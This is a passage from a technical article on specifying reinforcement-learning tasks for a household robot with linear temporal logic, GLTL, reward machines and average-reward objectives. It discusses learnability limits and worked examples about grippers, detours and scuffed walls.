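A robot that tried the second gripper for 10,000 steps would have only a 1% chance of seeing it slip. No finite number of trials can distinguish a gripper that never slips from every gripper that slips very rarely, since the true rate could be one in a billion or even lower. Yet the formula gives these grippers opposite scores.

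Littman and colleagues use an environment of this kind to argue that LTL is too unforgiving for a learner. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a mistake a million steps away hardly affects the return. A policy that is optimal in a slightly inaccurate model of the environment is therefore still close to optimal in the real one.

### Operators that expire

Geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL) gives each temporal operator a fixed chance μ of expiring at every step. "Always hold the vase" then means holding it until the operator expires, and "avoid b until g" means reaching g without entering b before the operator expires. With μ = 0.01, an operator lasts about 100 steps on average. (The paper uses μ for the chance of continuing in one place and for the chance of expiring in another. The second meaning applies in everything that follows.)

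If a gripper slips with probability ε per step, its score is about μ/(μ + ε), which falls gradually as slips become more common.

| Chance of a slip per step | Score under LTL | Score under GLTL, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

A learner that mistakes the second gripper for the first now loses almost nothing.

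To train a robot on a formula, software first turns it into a specification process, which remembers the events that matter. For "avoid b until g", the process has three possible statuses: pending, accepted and rejected. It starts as pending and changes as follows at each step:

1. If g is true, the status becomes accepted.
2. If b is true and g is not, the status becomes rejected.
3. If neither is true, the operator expires with probability μ and the status becomes rejected. Otherwise it stays pending.

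The software then combines this process with the environment, so each state of the combined problem records the robot's location and the current status. The run ends when the status becomes accepted or rejected, and acceptance earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is therefore the probability of satisfying the formula, and a standard algorithm can maximise it.

In the slip example, a₁ scores 0 and a₂ scores (1 − p)(1 − μ)², because the operator has two chances to expire on the way. So a₂ still scores higher for every p below 1.

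Longer formulas need more statuses. Littman and colleagues give an example on a grid of 25 coloured cells, where the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green one. Each move has a 2% chance of going in a wrong direction. Combining the grid with the specification process gives 98 states, about four times as many as the grid alone.

The same formula specifies the task in two grids. In the second, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent walks around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because the ban on blue ends once it has reached red. This task would be hard to specify with a plain reward, since red and green would both need a positive value and the agent could stay at either.

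This small example directly demonstrates one specification working in two environments. Both grids use the same colours, and the software computed the best policy from known dynamics rather than learning it.

Formulas with one operator inside another raise a further difficulty. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, call GLTL's meaning unclear in such cases. The grid formula shows why. It contains "eventually (red and eventually green)", and each "eventually" expires separately. If the inner one expires while the agent is walking from red to green, the outer one usually remains active and starts the inner task again. The agent must then turn back and visit red a second time, although nothing on the grid has changed. (The papers don't discuss this case.)

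### When the safe route is much longer

For the formula "avoid b until g", GLTL is equivalent to the repair for the slip example that gives a reward of 1 at the goal, uses a discount factor of 1 − μ, and ends the run at the first bad state. GLTL therefore has the same weakness as that repair when routes differ in length.

Suppose μ is 0.01 and a ten-step route carries a 20% risk of a scuff. Its score is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. A safe route of 20 steps scores 0.82, so the robot takes it, as the strict task requires. If the safe route takes 50 steps, it scores 0.61, and the robot takes the risky one. The robot prefers the risky route whenever the safe route is more than about 22 steps longer.

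In general, the robot accepts a detour of up to log(1 − risk)/log(1 − μ) extra steps to avoid a given risk. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

| Chance of expiring per step, μ | Extra steps accepted to avoid a 20% risk | Extra steps accepted to avoid a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 2,231 | 100 |

With μ at 0.01, the robot will accept a 1% risk of a scuff to save two steps. By choosing μ, the designer has set how much risk the robot will take to save a step, even though she has not set a penalty for scuffs. A value of μ tuned in a small flat could be wrong in a large house, much like the fork robot's penalty of 0.3.

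A smaller μ makes the robot more patient but harder to train. At μ = 0.0001, a gripper that slips once in 1,000 steps scores 0.09 instead of 0.91, so the learner has to estimate slip rates far more precisely to choose well.

In 2021, Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward correctly specifies even the simple task "eventually reach the goal" for every set of dynamics. Their proof uses an environment with four states. One action goes straight to the goal but sometimes fails. The other leads to a waiting state. If the waiting state has no exit, the first action is right. If it has an exit to the goal, however rarely the robot finds it, the second action is right because it always succeeds eventually. Any discounted reward that favors the right action when there is no exit favors the wrong one when the robot finds the exit rarely enough. The result also covers rewards that depend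 on the whole history, so adding memory to the reward doesn't help.

How much this matters depends on whether the owner cares about time. Most people would not wait a year for a clean fork, so for them the value of the result should fall somewhat with delay. But a fixed deadline, like the one Hoshino and Nakahira use, would probably suit an owner better than a 1% chance of cancellation at every step. With a deadline of 100 steps, the safe 50-step route scores 1 and the risky route scores 0.8, as she would want.

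Littman and colleagues chose random expiry partly to keep the problem small. With random expiry, the specification process needs extra states only to track events, not elapsed time. Tracking the time left before a 100-step deadline on a 25-cell grid would require about 2,500 states, before counting any other memory.

### What no learner can guarantee

The gripper example concerns one formula in one environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) determines exactly which LTL formulas have this problem. Its standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires a learner to have a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials that the designer can calculate in advance. The calculation may use the number of states and actions and the accuracy required, but not the transition probabilities,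 which are unknown beforehand.

They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Hold the vase for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always hold the vase", "eventually reach the drawer" and "avoid b until g" do not.

The proof compares two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Picture a room with two buttons. In one version, the left button opens the door to the drawer with probability p at each press, while the right button opens a trapdoor with the same probability. In the other version, the buttons are swapped. A robot that has seen neither door open can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

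N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

trials. For 90% confidence, this comes to 16 trials when p is 0.1, 1,609 when p is 0.001, and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of trials is enough for every environment. The limit applies even to a learner that can start each trial in any state it likes.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the special case of "always stay safe".

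Yang and colleagues also tested published learning algorithms, including one from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) that turns a formula into rewards and discount factors. They ran it in a two-button environment, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. The number of samples the algorithm needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

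That algorithm eventually converges to the right policy if the discount factors are close enough to 1. But Alur and colleagues point out that how close they must be depends on the transition probabilities. The designer can keep the same formula in a new house, but the discount factors that software uses to turn it into rewards may need to change.

These are worst-case results. In the slip example with p = 0.3, a few dozen tries of each action would almost certainly show that a₂ is better. Learning becomes hard when the outcome depends on a very rare event and the robot has unlimited time for it to occur. A manufacturer may also know enough about its robots to rule out the worst cases. For example, if it knows that every possible event has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, it can conclude with about 95% confidence that an event that has not occurred in 3,000 trials is impossible.

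The other option is to change the task slightly, as GLTL does. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that GLTL meets its condition for learnability, which is that, for any accuracy the designer chooses, there is a number of steps after which later events can't change a run's score by more than that amount. With μ = 0.01, "avoid b until g" has less than a 1% chance of still being pending after 459 steps, so the learner can ignore almost everything that happens later. With μ = 0.001, it has to look ahead about 4,600 steps. Random expiry makes the formula learnable because later events are unlikely to affect the score, which is also why it makes long detours unattractive.

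### The same memory with ordinary rewards

A designer who wants the specification process's memory without the logic can use a reward machine. This is a small automaton with a finite number of memory states and two rules, one for how an event changes the memory and one for how much reward it earns. It suits the owner who values a delivery with any number of scuffs at 0.6 of a clean one:

| Memory | Event | Reward | New memory |
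|---|---|---|---|
| no scuff yet | scuff | 0 | scuffed |
| no scuff yet | fork in drawer | 1 | finished |
| scuffed | another scuff | 0 | scuffed |
| scuffed | fork in drawer | 0.6 | finished |

Once the state includes the memory, standard algorithms apply. Changing 0.6 to 0 gives the strict task.

Alur and colleagues distinguish reward machines that read the states of one particular environment from abstract ones that read only labels. The machine in the table is abstract, so a designer can move it to another house without rewriting it. Yang and colleagues (2023) proved that reward machines with discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, as GLTL is. The discount gives these machines the same trouble with long detours.

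Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step removes that problem. For the task "reach the drawer", the machine can give a reward of 0 until the fork arrives and 1 on every step after that. Over an endless run, the average approaches 1 whether the delivery took ten steps or 10,000. Each route's value then equals its probability of success, which is 1 for the safe 50-step route and 0.8 for the risky ten-step route. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for any task of reaching a goal or staying safe, under any dynamics.

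One drawback is that a robot loses nothing by waiting a year before it sets out. Another is that the gripper problem returns, because an average over an endless run is as sensitive to very rare events as an LTL formula is.

Average-reward objectives also need memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, so an ordinary reward can't distinguish a car that stops once from one that never stops. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the count is exactly one.

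Some formulas cannot be captured by any abstract machine, even when rewards are averaged over time. Alur and colleagues show this for "visit the charger again and again, forever". A robot satisfies this formula whether it charges every hour or once a month, but a machine with finite memory must give a higher average reward for constant charging than for extremely rare charging. The robot may then risk breaking down permanently to reach a place where it can charge constantly, even though rare charging would have been certain to satisfy the formula.

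*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that every LTL formula nevertheless has a suitable machine with average rewards if the machine can read the environment's states as well as the labels. Software can build this machine without knowing the transition probabilities. A house with different rooms would need a different machine, but software could generate that one from the same formula. The paper also gives an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. How long this will take can't be known in advance, which is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues.

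### Following formulas the robot has not seen before

Even when one formula suits every house, the robot must still learn how to satisfy it. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) notes that many researchers train an agent on a single fixed formula, so the agent needs new training for each new formula. The paper's method instead trains one policy that takes the formula as an input and is meant to follow new formulas without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation.

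An earlier system of this kind, LTL2Action, uses a neural network to encode the formula's structure. After each step, the system replaces the formula with the part that remains to be done. For example, once the agent on the coloured grid has reached red, only "eventually green" is left. The policy can then treat the remaining formula as its current task.

Other methods split a formula into subgoals and send the agent to them one at a time. This simplifies learning but can make the agent short-sighted. Suppose the fork robot must pick up a fork and then reach the drawer. One fork is three steps away but 20 steps from the drawer, and another is five steps away and two steps from the drawer. A robot that considers only the first subgoal takes the nearer fork and needs 23 steps in total instead of seven. Under GLTL with μ = 0.01, this would lower its score from 0.93 to 0.79. (This example is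 not in the papers.)

The 2026 paper tries to give the policy more information about the task by describing each stage with a logical expression taken from the formula's automaton. LTL2Action's successors are also tested on harder tasks. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) uses eight complex formulas from earlier work and adds eight with longer sequences and more things to avoid. One formula requires the agent to avoid a until it reaches b, then avoid c until it reaches d, then avoid e until it reaches f. Six labels can fill that pattern in 720 orders, so training a separate policy for each would be slow even for this one kind of task.

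This kind of transfer is mainly to new formulas in the same environment, whereas the manufacturer of the fork robot wants to use the same formula in different houses. A policy that can follow all 720 instructions in one kitchen may still fail to navigate another. The robot would have to train in many houses or learn again in each one, though nobody would have to find new reward values for each house.

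### Labels, degrees of success and sparse rewards

The formula "avoid scuffs until the fork is in the drawer" carries over to a new house only if the robot can recognise a scuff there. Yang and colleagues' 2023 definition of an "environment-generic" objective includes this condition by requiring a separate labelling function for each environment. By that definition, even the ordinary discounted sum of rewards is environment-generic, with each environment's reward function serving as its labelling function. So a specification can be formally independent of the environment even if someone has to redo the labelling for each new environment.

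Mistakes in the labels can reverse the robot's choice. In the slip example with p = 0.3, if a detector misses the brief scrape on a₁ more than 70% of the time, a₁ appears to succeed more often than a₂, and the robot learns to choose a₁. The same detector might work well on dark walls and fail on pale ones.

False alarms have a subtler effect. One reported scuff is enough to reject the run, so a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step acts like a second expiring operator. With μ = 0.01, the longest detour the robot accepts to avoid a 20% risk then falls from 22 extra steps to 11. (These calculations are not in the papers.)

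A plain formula also has no degrees of success. If every route in a house leaves at least one scuff, they all score 0, and the robot has no reason to prefer a delivery with one scuff to staying put or scraping along every wall. The owner would have to say what she wants when a perfect delivery is impossible. A reward machine can express this, but only if she supplies a number such as 0.6. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) presents a method that needs no such number when one requirement has strict priority. The learner first satisfies the formula as well as it can, then uses an average reward to choose among the policies that do so. The method relies on assumptions about the structure of the environment.

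Discounted LTL, the subject of the 2023 paper by Alur and colleagues, gives each run a graded score that depends on timing. Reaching a goal on step n scores λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor. Avoiding failure until step m scores 1 − λᵐ, and a run that has to do both gets the lower of the two scores. In an example not from the paper, the task is "deliver the fork and never scuff a wall" and λ = 0.99. A clean delivery on step 100 scores 0.37, while a scuff on step 60 followed by a delivery on step 65 scores 0.45. A scuff on step 5 with delivery on step 10 would score only 0.05, so a robot using the narrow passage does best to wait about 60 steps before scraping through. Putting off failure makes sense for a machine that will eventually wear out, but a late scuff damages the paint as much as an early one.

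Finally, a reward of 1 on acceptance is sparse. If an agent moving at random had a 1% chance of reaching red safely and then a 1% chance of reaching green, it would receive its first reward after about 10,000 attempts. The specification process's memory records how far the agent has got, so software can give a reward of 0.5 when the agent reaches red and 0.5 when it reaches green, and subtract the first 0.5 if the run fails in between. The total is still 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so the best policy stays the same by the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell.

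These rewards come from the formula, so they carry over to a new house. They don't help the robot find red in the first place. To help it do so, the designer could add a potential based on the distance to red, which would require a map of each house. A wrong map might slow learning, but it would not change the best policy.
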